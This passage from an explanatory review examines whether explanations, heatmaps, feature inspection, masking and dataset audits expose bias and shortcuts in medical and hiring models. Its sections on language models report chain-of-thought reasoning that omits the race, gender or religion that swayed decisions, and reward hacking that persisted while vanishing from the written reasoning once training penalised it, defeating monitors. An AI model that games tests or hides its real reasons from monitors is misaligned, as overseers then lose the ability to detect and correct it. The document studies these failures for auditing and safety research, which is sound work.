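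Earlier studies that Goyal and colleagues cite also found that people can judge a model unfair and still make unfair decisions. In work by Schoeffer and colleagues, explanations that highlighted a protected attribute made people see the model as less fair and override it more often, even when overriding it made the outcome less fair. Wang and colleagues found that explanations led participants to make less fair decisions even after they no longer had the model.

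All the participants in Goyal and colleagues' study made decisions about individual applicants, and at first nobody mentioned fairness to them. An auditor would start by calculating parity, which requires ten predictions and no explanations.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested how seeing such a measurement affects people's decisions. In their experiment, 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a picture of the model's supposed ethnic bias. The profiles came from the COMPAS data, but the researchers had assigned each criminal history to people of both races and both sexes. Decisions made with the picture showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than decisions people made alone. The researchers had balanced the AI recommendations, and the improvement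 in fairness over recommendations without the picture was marginal.

The bias figures in the pictures were random numbers, so participants had no real bias to discover. Daish and colleagues' results show how decision-makers respond to a warning about bias, but someone else has to find the bias first.

### Trust rises more reliably than safety

In medicine, most researchers have asked clinicians whether they like and understand explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and rated 31 of them as having a high risk of bias. The median study had ten clinicians. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of these found an improvement, two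 found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

An explanation should raise users' trust only if the model deserves it, and a model that relies on a hidden shortcut does not. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding are also unreliable. In one of the more rigorous studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

Several of the better studies found that explanations added little or nothing to the prediction itself:

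- Among 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, those who saw the simplest display, with only the AI's prediction, were the most accurate. Adding confidence scores and maps of the tumour's location reduced accuracy and made the output harder to understand, without affecting trust.
- A group of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model and 88.5% with a model and heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the heatmaps led them to change were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect.
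- In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and heatmaps for COVID-19 while treating real patients. They did not change their diagnoses.

All three groups were bedside users. None of these experiments planted a systematic bias, so they show how clinicians use explanations in general but give only indirect evidence of whether clinicians would notice a shortcut.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) examined whether doctors read an AI's explanations when its recommendations are unsafe. They put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a screen showing the AI's recommended doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Some of these recommendations were unsafe. Every recommendation, safe or unsafe, came with four types of explanation,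 including similar training cases and the importance of each input.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. The physicians had apparently noticed something odd about the advice, but there is no good evidence that they used the explanations to check it. Their later opinions of how useful an explanation had been were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

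### Explanations in words

A written explanation might be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI help. The others were given output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

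Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over those without help and 7.2 points over those given a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support that explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis and its reasons were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. With the list of five, they gave the model's wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4 was wrong about only four to seven of the 20 patients, depending on the format.

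Part of the gain may reflect better advice, since GPT-4 was right about 16 patients when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this, but its advantage was not significant among the patients for whom all formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning may have become more willing to accept correct diagnoses but no better at rejecting wrong ones. This study also tested bedside users, and the errors were ordinary mistakes that did not share a common bias.

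### Making the reader compare

In the two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review where explanations improved safety, clinicians had to weigh alternatives. One study presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The studies involved only 10 and 16 clinicians, so the results are tentative. But they are consistent with Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, in which people who had already made their own estimate were not misled by the model's weights.

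Comparison may help a clinician reject a wrong diagnosis for one patient, but finding a shortcut usually requires comparing many patients. Eight studies in the review come closest to an audit: one to three specialists looked over a model's explanations without diagnosing anyone. These studies involved too few people and had no measured task, so they can't show how often a specialist would overlook a fault.

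## Does the written reasoning of a language model reveal its biases?

The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment could read both GPT-4's diagnosis and its step-by-step reasons. Language models now make many such predictions, including which patients need urgent care and which job applicants deserve an interview, and they often write out their reasons, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text is in plain language, reading it seems like an easy way to check a model for bias.

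A language model writes its own reasoning, whereas a separate method calculates an attribution from the model's behaviour. The model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each one depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. Reasons written before the answer can therefore influence it, but they need not include everything that influenced it. For example, a candidate's name might affect the final "yes" directly, or affect which parts of the résumé the model writes about.

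*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 model. The model judged two versions of a loan application that had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other, without giving religion as a reason in either case. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. Its stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

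### Changing one detail and checking the text

Researchers can test written reasoning without looking inside the model:

1. They make two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name or a hint about the right answer.
2. They run the model on both versions and save its answers and reasoning.
3. They repeat this for many cases and count how often the answer changes in each direction.
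4. Where the answer changed, they check whether the text gives the detail as a reason.

If the detail affects the answers but the text leaves it out, researchers call the reasoning unfaithful.

The third step matters because even a harmless change of wording can flip a close decision. Suppose a model judges 1,000 loan applications, each with a woman's name and with a man's. It approves 60 only with the woman's name and 20 only with the man's. If the name made no difference, the 80 flips should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

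(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20.

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 100,000 tries. The bias is (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points.

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

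Those models wrote out their reasons because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might make the text more complete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only one time in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). Readers can learn something important from such a mention, but they can't conclude from its absence that the model ignored the hint.

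### Race and gender in hiring

Hints are artificial, so in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested decisions that employers may actually use a language model to make. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

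These instructions worked with a simple prompt, and the four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested had racial gaps below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across the models and prompts, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

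Asking for written reasons sometimes changed the decisions. Three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. But the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

The reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either one.

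Some of the 63 flips may be due to chance, but the overall gap is too large for chance to explain them all. The instructions against discrimination may be part of the reason the model left race out of its text. Employers would probably include such instructions too, so the result is still relevant to them.

### Searching for biases that the text omits

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender, while Arcuschin and colleagues automated the whole test, including the choice of what to change. One language model read 30 sample cases, proposed details that might affect the decision, and explained how to add each detail to a case or remove it. Another model discarded the 42% of proposals whose edits would have changed too much else. The program then ran the test on up to 2,500 cases and dropped details early if they were unlikely to show an effect. It tightened the threshold for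 significance to allow for the number of details it tried.

A detail counts as an unmentioned bias if it shifts decisions significantly and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found these unmentioned biases:

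| Task | Whom the models favoured | Models affected | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Candidates with names or affiliations suggesting they are Black | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 points |
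| Loans | Applicants with good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Loans | Applicants who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 points |
| Admissions | Racial minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 points |

The results for English and formal writing show the value of an open search, because an auditor using a standard list of protected attributes would not have tested either one. Good English could also be a proxy for where an applicant was born. Some other details that affected the models' decisions, such as how near a candidate lived, did appear in their written reasoning, so the reasoning reveals part of what influences those decisions.

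The researchers tested the method on planted biases by instructing a model to favour or disfavour applicants with certain characteristics. They told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning in 40 cases and to state it in another 40. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the right direction each time, and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because the program that checks the text wrongly classified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias.

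The 30% limit is harder to justify when many flips are due to chance. In the test on religion, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. The reported significance level implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If changes of wording caused all 130 flips against the minority religion and another 130 in its favour, religion was decisive in only about 90 cases. A model that cited religion in exactly those cases would do so in about 26% of the flipped responses. That is below the 30% limit, so the method would still count the bias as unmentioned. Claude's rate is less than half of that 26%, so it probably did omit religion, but the omission is less extreme than it appears from the raw figure.

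The method can also make the opposite error and miss a bias because the model mentions a detail while denying that it matters. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about race and gender far more than the other models. It cited one detail related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage, but in loan decisions it described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts even this dismissal as a mention, so if the detail did affect the loan decision, the method would not report an unmentioned bias, even though Grok's explanation would be false.

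Training a model to reason at length did not obviously reduce the number of biases it left unmentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a related model without that training and found the same number of unmentioned biases in loan decisions, though the biases themselves differed.

### Reading the internals of a clinical model

A model's internal activations may show race even when the text leaves it out. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) examined two small language models from Google using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model and looked for the features that best predicted whether the patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but the best single feature predicted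 it with an AUC of 0.63 in one model and 0.72 in the other.

In both models, the best feature was active on phrases such as "African American". It was also active on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on words about cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds. Someone who read only the models' answers might never have suspected these associations.

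Ahsan and Wallace relabelled the features using clinical text because the existing labels could be misleading for hospital notes. An existing catalogue described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

They next asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent, while artificially increasing the activity of the race feature. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Increasing a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The prompt had asked the models to state the patient's race first, and they mostly wrote that the patient was Black, but their explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

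Ahsan and Wallace conclude that the explanations were unfaithful. However, the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so increasing it may have made the model treat the patient as violent without inferring anything from race. In that case, leaving race out of the explanation would be less of an omission. Changing only the stated race in a patient's notes is a cleaner test, which they used for their more realistic tasks.

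### Does switching off the race features remove the bias?

Ahsan and Wallace first tried an easy task, in which the models invented a patient with a given condition. They compared switching off the race feature with simply telling the model to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black:

| Condition | No change | Instruction | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
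| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature worked better than the instruction every time, which confirms that it influenced the output.

In the realistic tasks, the models read a patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or decided whether to give the patient pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace wrote each case once with a Black patient and once with a White one, and measured the gap between the two versions in the log-odds of answering "yes". The gap was significant for all five combinations of task and model. The largest was 0.51, for fibroids, which is enough to raise a probability of 50% to 62%. For pain medication, one model favoured Black patients and the other favoured White patients.

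Switching off all the features related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, had almost no effect. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and by 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and did not change it in the other three cases. Doing the same in five layers at once worked no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, but in the cocaine task it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

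Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out and more entangled with medical concepts when a model reads real notes. This would also make detection harder, because an auditor would have to work out whether a feature that looks medical carried information about race. Lee and colleagues make a broader criticism consistent with this result, pointing out that changing one feature often affects several behaviours and that several features can affect the same behaviour.

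Karvonen and Marks had much more success by editing a whole direction in the activations instead of separate features. They averaged a model's activations over prompts about White people and over prompts about Black people, and took the difference as the direction for race. If **u** is this direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit replaces each activation **v** with

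**v** − (**v** · **u** − b) **u**.

In every layer, Karvonen and Marks set each activation's value along the race and gender directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 6 along a direction and the other 2, every activation gets the value 4 there and keeps its other components. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always stayed under 2.5. Scores on a general test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

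When the researchers removed other clues to race and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse. Editing the race direction also greatly reduced this preference, even though the direction came from separate prompts that did not use colleges. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not merely to the colleges' reputations.

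The two studies used different models, tasks and edits, so they don't show why one edit worked and the other failed. Karvonen and Marks had also already measured the bias by changing names before they made the successful edit. Their method needs examples of the attribute it removes, so it would not have found the preference for formal writing.

### What happens when training penalises the text?

A developer who finds biased or dishonest reasoning might want to penalise it during training. Evidence on this comes from reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly, such as by making a program pass its tests without fixing it. While assessing its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google analysed an earlier training run that had applied training pressure directly to a model's written reasoning.

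The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew in line with the signs, to 126. The number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while hacking became more common and much harder to see.

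In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease. The run was small and did not produce a released model, but OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. According to Naru News, when OpenAI penalised a model's reasoning, the model hacked less but did not stop, and it no longer wrote about its remaining hacks.

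Such a penalty can destroy the advantage of monitoring a model's reasoning, which the same OpenAI research measured. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the model quit the tests early so that they appeared to pass, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

None of these studies penalised a model for mentioning race or gender, so applying the result to bias is an inference. But if a developer penalises any hiring decision whose reasoning mentions gender, the model can avoid the penalty either by ignoring gender or by using it without mentioning it, and the text looks the same in both cases. A safer penalty would depend on the decisions, for example on whether the answer changes with the candidate's name.

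Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their choices affect it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects this ability to decline as models become more capable. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and some kinds of training can give models more control over what they write. Constantin reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that safety researchers already see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra model.

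In hiring, a model's written reasoning was still a poor guide to its biases in 2025. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs it to solve a hard problem. Screening a résumé is much easier, so a model can decide without written reasoning and then write a plausible justification.

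## What does inspection add to other tests?

Karvonen and Marks found the racial gap in hiring by changing the names on résumés and counting the interviews. The models' written reasons added nothing. Auditors can run several tests like this that ignore a model's reasoning, and each has its own blind spot:

| Test | Flaws it can catch | What it needs | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Shortcuts and overfitting that fail elsewhere | Cases with known outcomes from another place or time | The cause, or shortcuts that also work there |
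| Error rates by subgroup | Worse predictions for one group | Each person's group and a trustworthy outcome | The cause |
| Changing one input | Reliance on a suspected input | A model the auditor can run, and a way to change only that input | Anything nobody suspected |
| Removing the relevant part | Clues outside that part | Outlines of the relevant part, and often retraining | Which clue it was, or a wrong feature inside that part |
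| A baseline that sees only metadata | Outcomes that circumstances predict | Records such as age, sex and scanner | Whether the model uses those circumstances |

### When the average at a new hospital looks fine

External validation exposed the pneumonia model that recognised hospitals, but average accuracy across all the new patients can hide a failure in one group of them. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the hospital that supplied the training data. At a second hospital, A is correct for 850 of 1,000 patients and B for 800, so A still looks better. But within a group of 300 of those patients, A could be correct for 180 and B for 240.

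Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. This is the MIT work that Jarvis describes. For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models, then recorded each model's accuracy on familiar data and which of the new cases it got right. For a chosen group size, a program looks for the set *s* of new cases that minimises

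corr(accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on *s*),

where the correlation runs across the models. If it is negative, models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse on those cases.

The chest X-ray models learned from four collections to separate normal from abnormal scans, and the researchers tested them on 71,433 scans from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all of these scans but −0.60 over a selected group of 55,000. Random groups kept a strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero for the scans that models most often got wrong, so the program had not simply collected the hard cases. The researchers also chose the groups with one set of models and calculated the correlations with another.

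Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". In the paper, these percentages are the sizes of the largest groups with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower: 6% for sketches of everyday objects and 75% for the chest X-rays. A correlation of −0.3 is weak, so the paper shows less than the quotation suggests.

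Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to shortcuts. Another possibility is that the hospitals label scans differently, since a model that closely matches one hospital's labeling will match another's less well. The search doesn't show what the models rely on, so it can't settle which explanation is right. The researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected photographs apart, but the results were inconsistent. They warn that people may be unable to understand or name many of the features involved.

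Few hospitals could repeat this search, which needed at least 610 models for one dataset and 1,010 for another. The researchers have published the groups they found in public datasets.

### Equal error rates, unequal decisions

Comparing a model's performance across groups can reveal a problem that isn't visible in its overall performance. The review *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in which chest X-ray models missed disease more often in under-served patients. Such comparisons need a trustworthy outcome measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues showed by comparing costs with illness.

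This comparison is still necessary when a model is readable. In a simulated audit, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* found a gender gap of 0.256 on a fairness measure for a readable logistic regression. The gap for a random forest was 0.055, which could easily be due to chance.

A model can also have equal error rates for two groups while deciding their cases differently. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked five language models to rate the urgency of 120 real emergency cases on a five-level scale, using versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race. Changing the race from White to Black changed the rating in 6.2% to 10.6% of first answers, depending on the model. In 71% to 90% of these changes, the model rated the case as more urgent when the patient was Black.

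However, the average error against the levels recorded at the hospital differed between the two versions by at most 0.034 levels, though only 60 cases had a reliable recorded level. The difference can be this small because corrections and new errors cancel out. If the word "Black" moves five patients from the wrong level to the right one and five from the right level to a wrong one, the error rate stays the same, even though the word has changed how ten patients are treated.

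Wang and colleagues also had teams of five agents discuss each case and agree on how urgent it was. In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the teams rated Black patients' cases as more urgent on average. Removing every mention of race before the final step did not help, because the agents' earlier ratings already reflected race. An auditor reading the records one at a time would probably have missed the bias, because each decision looked defensible on its own and the bias shows only when two versions of the same patient are compared.

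Comparing a model's predictions before and after changing a patient's race is easy when race is a word in a text, but harder when it is a signal in an X-ray. Even in a text, changing the word leaves proxies such as the patient's address in place.

### Covering the lungs

Masking, which removes the medically relevant part of an image, doesn't require testers to suspect a particular source of bias. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied it to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They trained networks to detect five conditions, using five versions of the images: the full image, the image with the lungs removed, the image with a whole box around the lungs removed, only the lungs, and only the box.

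The networks did well on images masked the same way as their training images, even when the box was blacked out. AUCs for effusion (fluid around the lungs) ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. For pneumonia, networks trained and tested with the box blacked out had AUCs of at least 0.74.

Birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam could explain some of this. A logistic regression that used only these three variables had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The masked images therefore contained further clues, though the baseline can't show whether the networks used age or sex.

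For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, they performed near or below chance for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). When the researchers gradually enlarged the blacked-out area, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the whole image was black.

Some clues outside the lungs are legitimate, because fluid collects around the lungs and the heart lies between them. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 images. The resident found only two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The resident also found many of the other images difficult, partly because the beam direction wasn't given. One reader is a small sample, but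 the resident did far worse than the networks.

The results for networks trained with the box blacked out are strong evidence that the collection contains clues outside the lungs, although the size and position of the box depend on the lungs and may reveal something about them. The results for networks trained on full images are more direct evidence of what an ordinary model uses, but those networks were not trained on images with a black mask, and the mask itself can change a prediction.

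The researchers also tested the networks on 22,004 full X-rays from the NIH. Those trained on full images had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on the condition, and those trained without the box had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58. This fits the idea that the clues were specific to PadChest. But networks trained only on the lungs also did poorly, and none of the networks trained on masked images had been trained on full ones.

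Inspection with SHAP added one recognisable possible shortcut. For an enlarged heart, the maps sometimes marked both the heart and a pacemaker, one of the clues Pahde and colleagues had searched for. In images without lungs, the maps often marked areas at the edge that nobody could interpret. Sourget and colleagues add that SHAP may miss a clue that runs through every image, such as scanner noise.

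### The right region, the wrong feature

The same test gave reassuring results on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the size of the disc with the hollow at its centre. Sourget and colleagues report these AUCs for networks trained and tested on the same version:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
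|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the box | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks performed near chance, as they should. SHAP also highlighted the disc, along with the borders of the eye, where the three cameras leave different text and edges.

The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs only, and the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0, meaning that they ranked every diseased eye above every healthy one. The networks may have learned to use disc size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, instead of the comparison doctors make. The test doesn't quite prove this, because enlarging the visible area also reveals a ring of tissue that those networks had never been shown. But neither masking nor a heatmap could have revealed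 this possibility, since both show only where a network gets its information.

Another form of inspection, comparing the model's internal activations, was misleading because it suggested that the disc hardly matters, which the AUCs contradict. The activations for a full photograph were much closer to those for the same photograph without its disc (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum) than to those for the disc alone (0.69). Sourget and colleagues suspect this is because the photographs with and without the disc share most of their pixels.

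### Checking the data before training a model

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), checks a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it. It calculates two numbers for each recorded attribute, such as the year of a photograph. The preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. In July 2026, ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported the tool's publication.

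The first is utility, which measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Take the two hospitals from the start, with pneumonia rates of 90% and 10%. The uncertainty is 1 bit for someone who doesn't know the hospital and 0.47 for someone who does, so the hospital's mark has a utility of 0.53. The second number is detectability, which measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high. (The tool also adjusts utility for the number of categories.)

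The year and the original image height and width ranked highest in a set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. Their utility was about 0.05, and their detectability was 0.86 to 0.89 even though the researchers had shrunk all images to the same size. These attributes probably indicate the camera or clinic. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.42) but had a utility of zero.

Drenkow and colleagues tested how much harm a utility as low as 0.05 could do. They planted an artificial mark with that utility, trained a model, and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is a rough worst case.

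The tool also works on text. In two of three tasks on stigmatising language in medical notes, the clinical specialty was a stronger clue than the patient's race or sex. Specialty can still act as a proxy for race, since about 95% of the paediatric patients in these data were Black.

An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly invisible artefacts that its developers had planted. But this kind of audit can rank only attributes that somebody has recorded. For example, ICT&health mentions that one of the skin clinics often put rulers in its photographs, and the tool could rank rulers only if someone had labelled the photographs that contain them. Genuine signs of disease also score highly on both measures, so experts have to judge which attributes on the list are artefacts. And a high score does not show that a particular model uses the attribute.

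### An audit in order

*Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes four stages for auditing models that predict whether proteins interact. The auditor measures performance, tests the model on independent data, changes the data or model to confirm or reject a suspected bias, and removes the bias if it is confirmed. Inspection can suggest which bias to test for in the third stage.

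Suppose a hospital audits a pneumonia model that has an AUC of 0.92 on its own scans:

1. **Is something wrong?** At a second hospital the AUC is 0.76. A baseline that sees only the scanner and department predicts pneumonia at the first hospital with an AUC of 0.80, so a shortcut was available.
2. **What might it be?** The auditor looks at 50 heatmaps each for correct alarms, false alarms, correct all-clears and missed cases. In the false alarms, the heatmaps often highlight a label that one department prints on its scans.
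3. **Is that the cause?** The auditor replaces the label with matching background in the 50 false alarms, and 30 of them change to "healthy". Replacing a random patch of the same size changes only two.
4. **Does removing it help?** After retraining on images without labels, the AUC at the second hospital is 0.84.

The second step's comparison of correct and incorrect predictions comes from a checklist by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. They also recommend combining explanations of the whole model with measures of fairness between groups.

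The drop in the first step could have many causes, such as sicker patients or different equipment. The heatmaps narrow these down, and replacing the label tests whether it contributed to the drop. Without the heatmaps, the auditor might never have thought of the label. The AUC is still below 0.92 after the repair, so the auditor should go back to the second step, although the second hospital's patients may just be harder to diagnose.

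In their COVID-19 audit, DeGrave and colleagues followed the first three steps. They found a drop in accuracy, examined heatmaps, and then swapped markers. The eye photographs show why it is risky to stop when the first step finds nothing. Masking revealed no problem there, and doubts about disc size arose only because the researchers went on to test it.

### When inspection is the only option

Auditors who lack outside data can still use tests other than inspection. Badgeley and colleagues exposed bias in their hip-fracture model by matching patients within one hospital system, and auditors can mask images or change inputs at any site. But matching requires records of the relevant circumstances, and auditors need to suspect a particular feature before they can test it by changing the input. If a single centre treats a rare disease, keeps few records about its scans and has no particular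 suspicion, an auditor can do little except mask images and inspect the model's reasoning. Masking could show that there are clues outside the relevant area, but only inspection could suggest what they are.

Good evidence from new patients is often scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared by the FDA to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients and few comparisons between subgroups. The count excludes tests on existing records from other hospitals, so external validation is probably more common than the count suggests.

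Inspection is also hard to replace when no available dataset contains the cases that would expose a flaw, as with the asthma pattern and the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia models. A tester who has read the heart-rate curve can confirm the error by entering a rate of 80 and watching the score rise, but would have had little reason to try this before seeing the curve.
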